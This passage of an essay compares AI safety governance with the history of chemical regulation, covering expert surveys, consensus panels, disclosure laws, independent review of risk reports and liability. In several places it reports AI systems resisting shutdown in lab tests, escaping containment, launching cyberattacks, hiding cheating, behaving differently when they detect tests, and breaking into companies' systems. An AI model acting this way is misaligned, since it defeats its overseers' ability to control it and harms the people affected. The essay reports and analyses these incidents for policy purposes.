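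Both groups conclude that capabilities are improving quickly. The 2026 Safety Report singled out mathematics, coding and autonomous operation, according to PR Newswire (2026). On safety, the UN panel agreed on several strong statements:

- Capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them.
- Developers lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.
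- In laboratory tests, some models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.
- Developers can do almost nothing to prevent misuse of an open-weight model after release.

The panel reached no confident conclusion on how AI will affect employment or economy-wide productivity. One American study found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The panel judged that AI is making it easier for non-experts to develop biological weapons, but could not say how large the danger is. It found little evidence on whether existing rules and voluntary policies work.

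Loss of control divides experts most. The first Safety Report, in 2025, found that some considered it implausible, some likely, and others fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. Bengio is unsure whether researchers will learn to align AI in time. "I really don't know," he said in an interview (Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*).

Surveys show a similar division. The following four had quite different samples:

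- **Extinction.** Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 and published the results in a journal in 2025. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something equally bad.
- **Concern.** Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would seek similar means, such as avoiding shutdown.
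- **Regulation.** The Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,013 experts in the United States. It found that 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years. The same share worried more that the government would regulate too little than too much.
- **Current methods.** The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (2025) surveyed 475 people, mostly researchers. It found that 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce human-level general intelligence.

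None of these was a random sample of everyone who works on AI, and only about 15% of the people Grace and colleagues invited took part. The answers also go out of date quickly. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, according to the United Nations panel. Someone who judged current methods in early 2025 might well answer differently now.

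In a more recent exercise cited by the panel, economists, AI researchers, policy specialists and experienced forecasters answered questions about the American economy. The median economist expected productivity to grow by 1.2% a year to 2030, or by 1.9–2.0% if AI advanced rapidly. Most of the disagreement was about how the economy would respond to a given rate of AI progress, so agreement on how fast AI will advance would settle only a small part of the dispute.

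Scientific agreement about frontier AI is somewhere between where it stood for CFCs in 1974 and in 1986. Most of the experts in these surveys accept that there is a serious hazard to study, as scientists did soon after Molina and Rowland's paper. They also have international assessments, which ozone researchers lacked for a decade. But the Academy's changing ozone estimates all described one physical quantity, and chemists could correct them by measuring reaction rates. AI researchers have no comparable measurement for determining whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 20%.

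In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the UN panel's definition of AI hardly mentions the people who design and train the systems. Policies based on that wording could obscure who is accountable. The objection has some merit, although the panel also names design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm.

The panel's independence is in dispute too. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the panel has close links to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN has acknowledged conflicts of interest. These links make it easier for a government to dismiss the panel's findings, as governments dismissed one another's ozone reports before 1986, but they do not show that any finding is wrong.

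### The case for a climate-style panel, and against waiting for it

The policy researcher Rishi Bommasani (2025) argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that AI scientists should pursue agreement more deliberately. He distinguishes between producing evidence, summarising it, and forming a consensus about what it means. He thought the Safety Report did the second well but that nobody was doing the third, though he was writing before the UN set up its panel. He proposed that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in 2024, lead the work of forming a consensus.

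His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN established in 1988. Governments and organisations nominate experts, who meet repeatedly and argue until they agree or can describe exactly where they differ. They use fixed terms for degrees of likelihood. Governments then edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

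Bommasani identifies two questions on which agreement would be immediately useful. EU law requires developers to test advanced models with "state of the art" methods, but researchers have not agreed on which tests qualify. They also dispute whether the computing power used to train a model is a sensible basis for deciding if a law should cover it. He proposes starting small, with a standing working group, a dedicated track for papers, and debates with surveys before and after.

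He responds to the objection that AI researchers are too divided by saying that climate scientists were also divided, and that people who disagree about the future can still agree on how to measure the present. He also rejects the claim that policy doesn't belong at a scientific conference, saying that NeurIPS already accepts policy papers and has often widened its scope.

Two other difficulties are harder to answer. The first, which Bommasani acknowledges, is that a search for consensus tends to favour moderate, well-quantified outcomes and play down extreme ones, which are the ones AI experts disagree about most. The second is speed. The IPCC has published six full assessments in 37 years. If the length of software tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about 380-fold in five years. The Safety Report's organisers have already added shorter updates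 between annual editions because the field moves too quickly, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

The climate record also shows the limits of scientific consensus. Since 1988, climate scientists have had the most elaborate process of any field for establishing agreement, the IPCC, yet global emissions are far higher now than they were then. The IPCC made the problem harder to deny but did little to lower the cost of solving it.

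In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that requiring strong evidence before acting can delay action. They compare such demands to the delaying tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. They also argue that the existing evidence is skewed, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers tend to study harms that are familiar and easy to measure. They propose starting with rules that generate evidence, and list 15 goals for such rules, including model registration, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

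One reply is that rules written on thin evidence may target the wrong thing. A law that covers models above a certain amount of computing power, for example, could burden harmless ones and miss dangerous ones. Another is that false alarms can be hard to undo, as with the saccharin labels, which lasted 23 years. These replies are strong against a ban or a licence requirement but much weaker against a duty to report incidents, which does little harm if the danger turns out to be small. For such a duty, *C* in the formula is low, so the threshold is low too.

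Bommasani and Casper agree more than their papers' titles suggest, since both want governments to obtain better evidence quickly. They differ mainly on what should happen in the meantime. The history of CFC regulation supports Casper's group on that point, because the first rules came while the estimates were still changing by a factor of four or more. The later stages support Bommasani, because 150 scientists speaking together helped to secure a treaty after separate national reports had not.

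### What could serve as AI's ozone measurement

The evidence for the ozone hole was convincing partly because British scientists had measured ozone at the same Antarctic station since the 1950s, with the same kind of instrument. They did not depend on CFC makers for the data. Less ozone also meant more ultraviolet light at the ground, so the finding was obviously connected to skin cancer.

On 23 September 2026, Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI agents had recently escaped containment, launched cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide cheating (Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). These incidents might play a role similar to that of the ozone hole, since they are as unexpected and easy to grasp. But they are separate events, and the public knows about many of them only because companies disclosed them. Nobody can tell whether the rate is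 rising without a count of how often agents behave this way and how much people use them.

The UN panel mentions several figures that could be candidates.

| Measure | Recent figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Length of software tasks that models can complete | Doubling every four to seven months | Measures ability, not harm |
| Security bugs fixed in the Firefox browser | 423 in April 2026, against 20–30 a month in 2025 | Counts successful defence as well as danger |
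| AI-generated child abuse images and videos found by the Internet Watch Foundation | More than 8,000 in 2025 | Covers one harm and depends on how hard people search |
| Entries in public incident databases | No agreed total | Depends on who reports, and lacks figures for use |

None of them is yet equivalent to the Antarctic series. The count of abuse images comes closest, because an outside body measures an actual harm, but it provides no information about cyberattacks or loss of control.

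Another problem with laboratory tests is that some models can recognise them and behave differently during them, whereas measuring ozone does not change it. A reassuring result may therefore mean either that the model is safe or that it has detected the test. Records of ordinary use partly avoid this problem, but they raise privacy questions, and the panel notes that developers have no common standard for analysing them.

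A more useful measure for loss of control would be the number of serious unauthorised actions per million hours of agent use. An independent body would need to set a fixed definition of "serious" so that figures from different years were comparable. EU law already requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, which could supply the number of events. The developers' records contain the hours of use.

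## Who has to produce the evidence

At the Surgeon General's 1925 conference on leaded petrol, Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist who advised the additive's makers, proposed a rule that shaped American policy on lead for four decades. The companies would stop selling the fuel if anyone could show that it endangered the public. Until then, he argued, sales should continue, because the country should not give up such a useful product on the basis of opinions. The Kehoe rule, as historians now call it, put the burden of proof on whoever objected to the fuel.

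The rule would have done less harm if the objectors could have done the research, but the industry paid for nearly all of it. To find out how much lead was normal, Kehoe tested villagers in rural Mexico who lived far from traffic. He concluded that lead in the body was natural and harmless because they had it too, but the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery. Few scientists could challenge him before Patterson's 1965 paper, and as long as nobody did, the companies kept selling.

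### What the EPA had to prove

In 1976 TSCA applied much the same rule to the roughly 62,000 industrial chemicals already on sale. To restrict one, the EPA needed substantial evidence of four things, according to Wilson and Schwarzman:

- The chemical presented, or would present, an unreasonable risk.
- The benefits of regulation outweighed the costs to industry and the lost value of the product.
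- The agency had chosen the least burdensome way to deal with the risk.
- No other law could deal with it adequately.

The EPA also had trouble getting the evidence, because it needed data on a chemical before it could make a company test it. It first had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, that people were heavily exposed to it, or that companies released it in large amounts. In its first 15 years under the act, the agency reviewed about 1,200 existing chemicals, although it believed that about 16,000 might be of concern. At that rate, reviewing all 16,000 would have taken 200 years.

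By 2009 the EPA had used its formal rule-making power to partly regulate only five existing chemicals or classes of chemicals: PCBs, CFCs, dioxins, asbestos and hexavalent chromium. Congress had ordered it to act on PCBs.

Asbestos was the main test, because few chemicals had a longer record of killing people. After ten years of work, the EPA banned most asbestos products in stages in 1989. It estimated that the rule would save 148 to 202 lives and cost $450–800 million. In October 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous, but held that the agency had not properly considered less burdensome options short of a ban. They also thought parts of the rule cost too much for the lives they would save, and remarked that swallowed toothpicks would kill more Americans over 13 years than the bans on asbestos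 pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save.

The court applied a test that Congress had written, and the EPA could have done more of the analysis. But ten years of work on asbestos had not been enough, so officials had little reason to try to ban a chemical they knew less about. The agency banned no other existing chemical under that section of the act before Congress amended it in 2016.

The 2016 amendments removed the "least burdensome" requirement and let the EPA order companies to run tests before it had shown a risk. They also gave the agency deadlines of about three years to evaluate each chemical and usually two more to issue a rule. The changes had some effect. In 2024 alone the agency issued final rules on five chemicals, including asbestos, as many as it had partly regulated in the act's first three decades.

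The EPA still has to make the case against each existing chemical, though. Sheldon Krimsky argues, in Gross and Birnbaum's summary, that the "unreasonable risk" standard hampered the agency under the original law and still does under the revised one. According to Legal Planet's essay *Everywhere and Forever All at Once*, the EPA was behind on all its major deadlines by 2024 and would need an estimated 1,500 years to clear the backlog even if it met them. Many of those chemicals probably don't need a full evaluation, but even if only a quarter of the backlog does, roughly the share the EPA once flagged, the work would take nearly 400 years.

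### The benzene decision

Courts also raised the burden of proof for workplace chemicals. In 1978 the workplace safety agency OSHA cut the limit for benzene in air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia. OSHA's policy was to treat any exposure to a carcinogen as unsafe unless someone proved otherwise, so it chose the lowest level feasible for industry.

The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980 by five votes to four. The leading opinion held that OSHA first had to show that exposure at the old limit probably posed a "significant" risk. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from cancer after drinking chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, it said, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from breathing petrol vapour might well be. It added that OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty and could err on the side of caution.

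OSHA then had to estimate the risk in numbers, and it did not restore the limit of 1 part per million until 1987. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan of Mount Sinai's medical school estimated that workers' exposure above that level during the nine-year delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 deaths from leukaemia.

The Court's demand had some logic, since a regulator that cannot roughly estimate a risk may spend heavily on a trivial one. But estimating a risk can take decades. Legal Planet reports that the EPA had been reassessing the cancer risk of dioxin for more than 30 years, with estimates that varied a thousandfold. The essay argues that industry promoted formal risk assessment because it would tie up agencies. The motive is harder to document than the delays, but a company with a product on sale gains from each additional year of analysis.

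### What DuPont and 3M knew about PFAS

The Kehoe rule works worst when the company that benefits from it also has the evidence. DuPont began using PFOA, a PFAS compound it bought from 3M, to make Teflon in West Virginia in 1951. 3M used a related compound, PFOS, in products such as the stain repellent Scotchgard. Much of what the two companies learned about these compounds became public only decades later, through lawsuits and journalism.

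| Year | Finding or disclosure | Who learned of it then |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Low doses enlarge rats' livers | DuPont |
| 1970 | PFOA is highly toxic when inhaled | DuPont |
| 1975 | Two university scientists find fluorine compounds in blood from blood banks and ask 3M about the source | 3M; other scientists in 1976 |
| 1978 | Monkeys given PFOS all die within about three weeks | 3M |
| 1981 | PFOA passes from a pregnant worker to her baby | DuPont |
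| 1984 | Tap water near the Teflon plant contains PFOA | DuPont |
| 1998 | PFOS is in the blood of the general public | The EPA, from 3M |
| 2001 | DuPont's internal documents on PFOA | The EPA, from a lawyer |

Robert Bilott, a lawyer, sued DuPont on behalf of a West Virginia farmer whose cattle were dying near one of the company's landfills. He obtained DuPont's files through the lawsuit and sent regulators a letter of almost 1,000 pages. 3M had gone to regulators earlier, and in 2000 it announced that it would stop making PFOS.

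For the first 37 of the 45 years between the 1961 finding and the EU's restriction, the American regulator did not know about the companies' main studies, so it could not have acted on them. The remaining eight years are about as long as a regulatory procedure usually takes.

Since 1977, American law has required companies to tell the EPA about substantial new evidence of risk. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million in penalties, and $6.25 million for environmental projects, for failing to report what it knew about PFOA. At the time it was the largest administrative penalty the EPA had ever obtained. 3M paid about $1.5 million the next year over late reports and other violations. These sums were far smaller than the billions of dollars in later settlements. They also came more than 20 years after DuPont should have reported the first of its findings.

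The sociologist Lauren Richter and colleagues used this history in *Non-Stick Science* (2018) to develop the idea of "unseen science", which is research that has been done but kept secret. It differs from "undone science", which nobody has carried out. A duty to disclose can reveal unseen science, but only a duty to test helps with undone science.

The 1975 inquiry shows that the secrecy was not complete. The two scientists suspected that the fluorine came from commercial products and published their results, but 3M staff claimed not to know the source. Outsiders had a clue for more than 20 years but could not easily follow it up without knowing which chemicals to look for. By then the compounds were almost everywhere. Legal Planet puts the share of Americans with PFAS in their blood at 97%.

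### When it pays not to test

Many companies never tested their chemicals. Wilson and Schwarzman cite an EPA evaluation which found that 85% of the notices for new chemicals contained no data on health effects, and 67% had no health or environmental data. The original TSCA required companies to hand over what they knew but not to find out more, so a company that tested its chemical took on a risk that a competitor could avoid by not testing.

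Some invented numbers make the incentive clearer. Suppose a new chemical would earn its maker $100 million. A thorough test costs $2 million and has a 10% chance of keeping the chemical off the market.

| Type of control | Expected profit if the company tests | Expected profit if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Post-market | $88 million | $100 million, minus any later losses |
| Pre-market | $88 million | Nothing, because it cannot sell |

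Testing yields the same expected profit in both rows, $88 million (90% of $100 million, minus $2 million), and only the profit from not testing differs. Under post-market control, a company that cares only about profit will test only if it expects not testing to cost it more than $12 million later, for example in lawsuits. Under pre-market control, it will test whenever the chemical is worth developing.

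On paper, REACH makes companies responsible for producing safety evidence. But campaigners say the authorities still take about a decade to control a harmful chemical, and Legal Planet reports that after almost 20 years of work, basic safety information is missing for the vast majority of chemicals on sale in the EU.

This is partly because REACH shifted only some of the burden of proof. Companies can register a chemical without persuading anyone that it is safe. Unless the chemical needs authorisation, the authorities have to make the case for restricting it, and sales continue while they do. The lag depends more on whether the product stays on sale during the dispute than on who writes the report.

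### What AI developers must test and disclose

Frontier AI developers test their products far more than most chemical companies did, and publish more of the results. Until recently they did so by choice. Three sets of rules now require at least some of it:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developers describe their own methods; no particular test is compulsory | Much the same | Developers must evaluate the most advanced models, including by trying to make them misbehave |
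| Publication | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same | Mostly confidential; the main report goes to the EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees who work on safety risks | No section of its own, so general state law applies | The EU's general whistleblower law has covered the AI Act since August 2026 |

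The European code, which the Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it also apply to developers that refuse to sign, as Meta did. The code requires every signatory to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. In most cases signatories must also bring in outside evaluators.

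SB 53 includes a duty that would have been useful against DuPont. Every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the state, a large developer must send California's emergency office a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The law also forbids materially false statements about such risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But it lets developers black out trade secrets in what they publish, and it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a developer that built a dangerous model with less computing could fall outside it.

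All three sets of rules require developers to produce evidence, but none requires them to convince an authority before releasing a model. An early version of New York's RAISE Act came closer by forbidding developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the final amendments removed that ban. The wording resembles TSCA's, but unlike TSCA, the bill would have applied the standard to the company before release.

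### What outside reviewers could see

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is one of the fullest disclosures by any developer. The August edition argues, claim by claim, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, widespread and undetected misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). It includes a review of the argument by Claude, the company's own model. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a gap in its chemical and biological filters that it had missed for eleven months.

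METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

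The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have been too reassured, even if every sentence in it was true. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and, to its credit, did neither, but a reviewer who needs a company's permission is in a weaker position than a regulator.

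METR had much more access for its next assessment, which dealt with AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This time Anthropic did make redactions, which covered most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster.

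Chemical companies also relied heavily on secrecy. According to Wilson and Schwarzman, the EPA reported in 2005 that 95% of notices for new chemicals contained something the company called confidential. Anthropic's justification is better than most, since publishing ways to speed up AI research might increase the danger under review. But outside scientists still cannot check a conclusion when they cannot see the main evidence for it. METR could at least tell readers that it had relied on redacted material and roughly what kind, which nobody could do for the PFAS studies.

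Outside review can also turn up evidence that the company did not know it had. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of security tests and disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real companies' systems. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed some records, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. In them they found a fourth break-in, from January, which had gone unnoticed for seven months. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

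Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. She points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims are often too vague to verify or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence. Competitors could then copy what works, scientists with no stake in the industry could join the argument, and readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

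### The dismissals at OpenAI

The other way internal evidence gets out is through employees. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers disagree about why, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI said an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few details.

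The researchers said the company had put its corporate interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The researchers feared that what the company said about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

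Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles confidential material, but a company that wanted to punish someone for speaking openly could give the same explanation. The case exposes a gap in the law. SB 53 protects safety staff who take concerns about catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include outside evaluators, even those the developer invited in.

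### Who would have to prove that a model is dangerous

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would leave the final burden of proof with the government. To block a model, the government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Outside evaluators would need no licence. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

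In some ways this burden is heavier than the one that defeated the asbestos ban. Under TSCA, the EPA could issue a rule first and defend it in court afterwards, and it only had to show that the risk was unreasonable, not that it was catastrophic. A closer parallel is a section of TSCA that lets the EPA ask a court to seize an "imminently hazardous" chemical. The agency has rarely used it. Most of the harms in the chemical record built up slowly, so officials could seldom have called one imminent.

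The draft has two advantages over TSCA. A judge can grant an injunction within days if the evidence is ready, whereas the asbestos rule took ten years. Requiring a judge's agreement also makes it harder for a government to block a model for political reasons.

The standard of proof is harder to defend. If "showing" has its usual meaning in civil cases, the government must prove that a catastrophe is more likely than not. Judged by expected losses, that standard is far too high when missing a hazard would be much worse than raising a false alarm. If wrongly allowing a dangerous model would do 99 times as much damage as wrongly blocking a safe one, the government should block a model once the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 1%. The government would need evidence from inside the company to meet either standard, so the draft's value depends heavily on what it would require developers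 to hand over.

The opposite approach is approval regulation, which governments use for medicines and aircraft. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines it as a system in which a regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Companies run more tests and follow the regulator's methods more closely because they need its permission for this product and for later ones.

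*Certified Safe* (2024) sketches such a system for AI, based on how the United States certifies aircraft. A developer planning a very large training run would first need authorisation. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would propose an experiment to show that the model met each one. The regulator would check the results before release and set conditions for use afterwards. *Certified Safe* argues that this could work because there are few developers and they use similar training methods.

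The most serious objection is that tests for AI are immature. Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong with a new medicine, such as liver damage, and have good statistics on how often it does. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that this holds for AI, where nobody can list all the possible harms or reliably estimate their probabilities. They also find it hard to define the regulated product, since developers and customers keep modifying a model. A regulator with poor tests would either block nearly everything or approve nearly everything and lend its authority to unsafe models. Even good procedures can fail if the regulator relies too much on the applicant. American officials certified the Boeing 737 MAX after delegating much of the work to Boeing's staff, and two crashes then killed 346 people.

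Approval would also take time. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every seven months, a six-month review would mean that models on sale could handle tasks only a little over half as long as those awaiting approval could. People would wait longer for useful products, and the gap between the models developers use internally and those available to the public would widen. An AI developer, unlike a drug company, can profit from a product without selling it, and *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned internal use among its main enforcement problems.

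Critics also object that approval would entrench large firms, which can most easily afford the tests. Chemical law offers some indirect support for this worry. Wilson and Schwarzman found that TSCA favoured old chemicals over new and possibly safer ones, because it imposed weaker requirements on chemicals already on sale. An AI law that exempted existing models would repeat the mistake, although hosted models go out of date so quickly that the advantage would not last long. Requiring approval only for the largest training runs would spare most small companies. But approval probably works best in an industry with few firms, as Carpenter and Ezell suggest, so the concentration that critics fear would also help the system work.

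They recommend learning from lighter forms of regulation first, while testing methods improve. An obvious place to begin would be to require tests without giving the regulator power to block a release. But they acknowledge that a drug regulator can dictate how companies test largely because it can refuse to approve the product. An AI regulator without that power may have to wait a long time for good tests, while developers continue to release models.

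## Liability and insurance

A court can make a company pay for the harm its product causes even if no regulator had the power to stop the sale. Companies have paid more than $80 billion over asbestos, PCBs and PFAS, mostly decades after people were exposed. Fear of such payments helped end some sales, but publicity or pressure from officials usually came first.

### How liability works, and when it fails

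A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has to treat that harm as a cost. If the expected damages exceed the profit, the company should redesign the product or stop selling it. A victim must prove that the company was careless under negligence law, but only that the product was defective and caused the harm under strict liability.

Insurance can give dangerous businesses a reason to take care before anyone gets hurt, because insurers can charge them more each year or refuse to cover them. This works only if the business creating the risk is the one that pays. In 1918 a statistician at the insurer Prudential reported that American and Canadian life insurers generally declined asbestos workers. These refusals left the workers without cover and cost the manufacturers nothing.

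Lawsuits also release evidence, because each side can demand documents from the other before trial. DuPont's files on PFOA reached regulators this way.

Liability deters a company less when the harm takes decades to appear. Suppose a product earns $200 million today and will cause $1 billion of illness in 30 years. At an interest rate of 7%, the company needs to set aside only $131 million now to pay every victim in full, so it still makes a profit. The managers who chose to sell the product will probably have retired before the illnesses appear.

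Proving who was harmed is also difficult. Suppose a cancer normally strikes 100 people in a town, and a chemical raises the number to 150. The chemical caused 50 cancers, but the chance that it caused any particular patient's cancer is only one in three. Civil courts usually require a probability above 50%, so all 150 patients would lose if they had only statistical evidence. Harm from asbestos was easier to prove because mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, rarely has another cause.

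Finally, a company cannot pay more than it has. If a product has a probability *p* of causing damage *D*, and its maker has assets *A*, the maker's expected payment is at most *p* × min(*D*, *A*). A company worth $1 billion has no more financial reason to prevent a $100 billion disaster than a $1 billion one.

### Asbestos: the rules came before the lawsuits

Clarence Borel installed asbestos insulation in Texas for 33 years and died before his case came to trial. The jury put his damages at about $79,000, and in September 1973 a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in *Borel v. Fibreboard*. The manufacturers said they could not have known about the danger to insulation workers. The court replied that a manufacturer must test its product and know it as an expert would, which was nearly the opposite of the Kehoe rule.

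| Year | US asbestos consumption (tonnes) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | – | Irving Selikoff publicises high death rates among insulation workers |
| 1971–72 | – | OSHA sets the first federal workplace limits |
| 1973 | 800,000 | The EPA bans most spraying of asbestos insulation; *Borel* follows |
| 1975 | 550,000 | – |
| 1980 | 360,000 | – |
| 1982 | – | Johns-Manville, the largest manufacturer, files for bankruptcy |
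| 1985 | 160,000 | – |
| 2000 | 15,000 | – |

Consumption peaked in the year of the ruling, but the ruling probably had little to do with the early decline. Publicity and workplace rules had come earlier, and few manufacturers had yet paid much in damages. Construction also slumped, with annual American housing starts halving between 1972 and 1975. British consumption fell from the mid-1970s too, although far fewer people sued there.

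Lawsuits better explain the later decline in asbestos use. Johns-Manville faced about 16,500 claims when it filed for bankruptcy, so any company still using asbestos could see what it risked. Consumption also kept falling after a court overturned most of the EPA's ban in 1991. Few manufacturers wanted to sell asbestos products, even though most were legal again.

The lawsuits also uncovered evidence. In 1977 lawyers obtained a 1935 letter in which the president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan told a colleague at Johns-Manville, "The less said about asbestos, the better off we are."

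Asbestos litigation compensated claimants poorly. The RAND Corporation estimated that about 730,000 people had filed claims by 2002, which cost companies and insurers $70 billion. Claimants kept about 42 cents of each dollar, and most of the rest went to legal costs. The trust that took over Johns-Manville's claims has at times paid only about 5% of a claim's assessed value.

### PCBs: a partial withdrawal

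Monsanto, which made most American PCBs, knew by the late 1930s that exposure at work could damage health, according to *Persistent Threats by Persistent Pollutants* (Hens and Hens, 2017). It began to withdraw PCBs only after Jensen and other scientists found them in wildlife in the late 1960s.

Internal papers later released in lawsuits show that in the autumn of 1969 a Monsanto committee listed continued sales and profits among its aims. A plan from the same period included the option of leaving the business at once, with a warning that liability would soar because stopping would look like an admission of guilt. "We can't afford to lose one dollar of business," a manager wrote in a February 1970 memo about moving customers to other fluids.

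Monsanto then stopped selling PCBs for "open" uses such as paints and plastics, from which they escaped easily, and kept selling them for sealed electrical equipment. American production fell from about 39,000 tonnes in 1970 to 16,000 in 1971, then rose to 18,000 in 1974. In 1972 the company required its remaining customers to sign agreements to cover any claims against it. It ended production in 1977, after Congress passed the ban but before it took effect.

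The fear of lawsuits therefore helped persuade Monsanto to give up the uses that were hardest to defend, years before the law required it, but it also gave the company a reason not to stop completely. American law now deals with part of this problem. Since 1975, federal courts have generally not allowed a plaintiff to use a later safety improvement as proof of earlier negligence.

In 2003, Monsanto and related companies agreed to pay $700 million to settle claims by residents of Anniston, Alabama, where PCB production had ended 32 years earlier.

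### PFAS: one exit before the lawsuits and one during them

| Date | Decision to stop production | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | 3M announces the end of PFOS | – |
| 2004 | – | DuPont: up to $343 million for residents near its Teflon plant |
| 2006 | DuPont joins an EPA programme to end PFOA by 2015 | – |
| 2017 | – | DuPont and its spin-off Chemours: $671 million for about 3,550 claims |
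| 2018 | – | 3M: $850 million to Minnesota |
| December 2022 | 3M announces the end of all its PFAS production by the end of 2025 | – |
| June 2023 | – | 3M: at least $10.3 billion to water suppliers; DuPont and related companies: $1.19 billion |

The settlements cannot have caused 3M's decision in 2000, because the first came four years later. The EPA was pressing the company about PFOS in people's blood, and the products made up only about 2% of its sales. Pressure from the regulator is the simpler explanation, though 3M may have foreseen lawsuits.

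When 3M announced in December 2022 that it would stop making PFAS, thousands of lawsuits were pending and the first big trial over drinking water was six months away. 3M said regulations were tightening and customers wanted alternatives. Both were true, but liability was probably a major reason too. The company sold about $1.3 billion of PFAS products a year, so the 2023 settlement cost roughly eight years of those sales.

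The 2004 DuPont settlement also paid for three independent epidemiologists and for blood tests on about 69,000 people. By 2012 the epidemiologists had found probable links between PFOA and six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. DuPont had agreed not to dispute that PFOA could cause any disease they linked to it, so each patient only had to prove that it had caused their own illness.

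### What the statistical studies measure

Few statistical studies test whether liability makes companies behave more safely, and those below concern pollution and accidents rather than decisions to withdraw a product.

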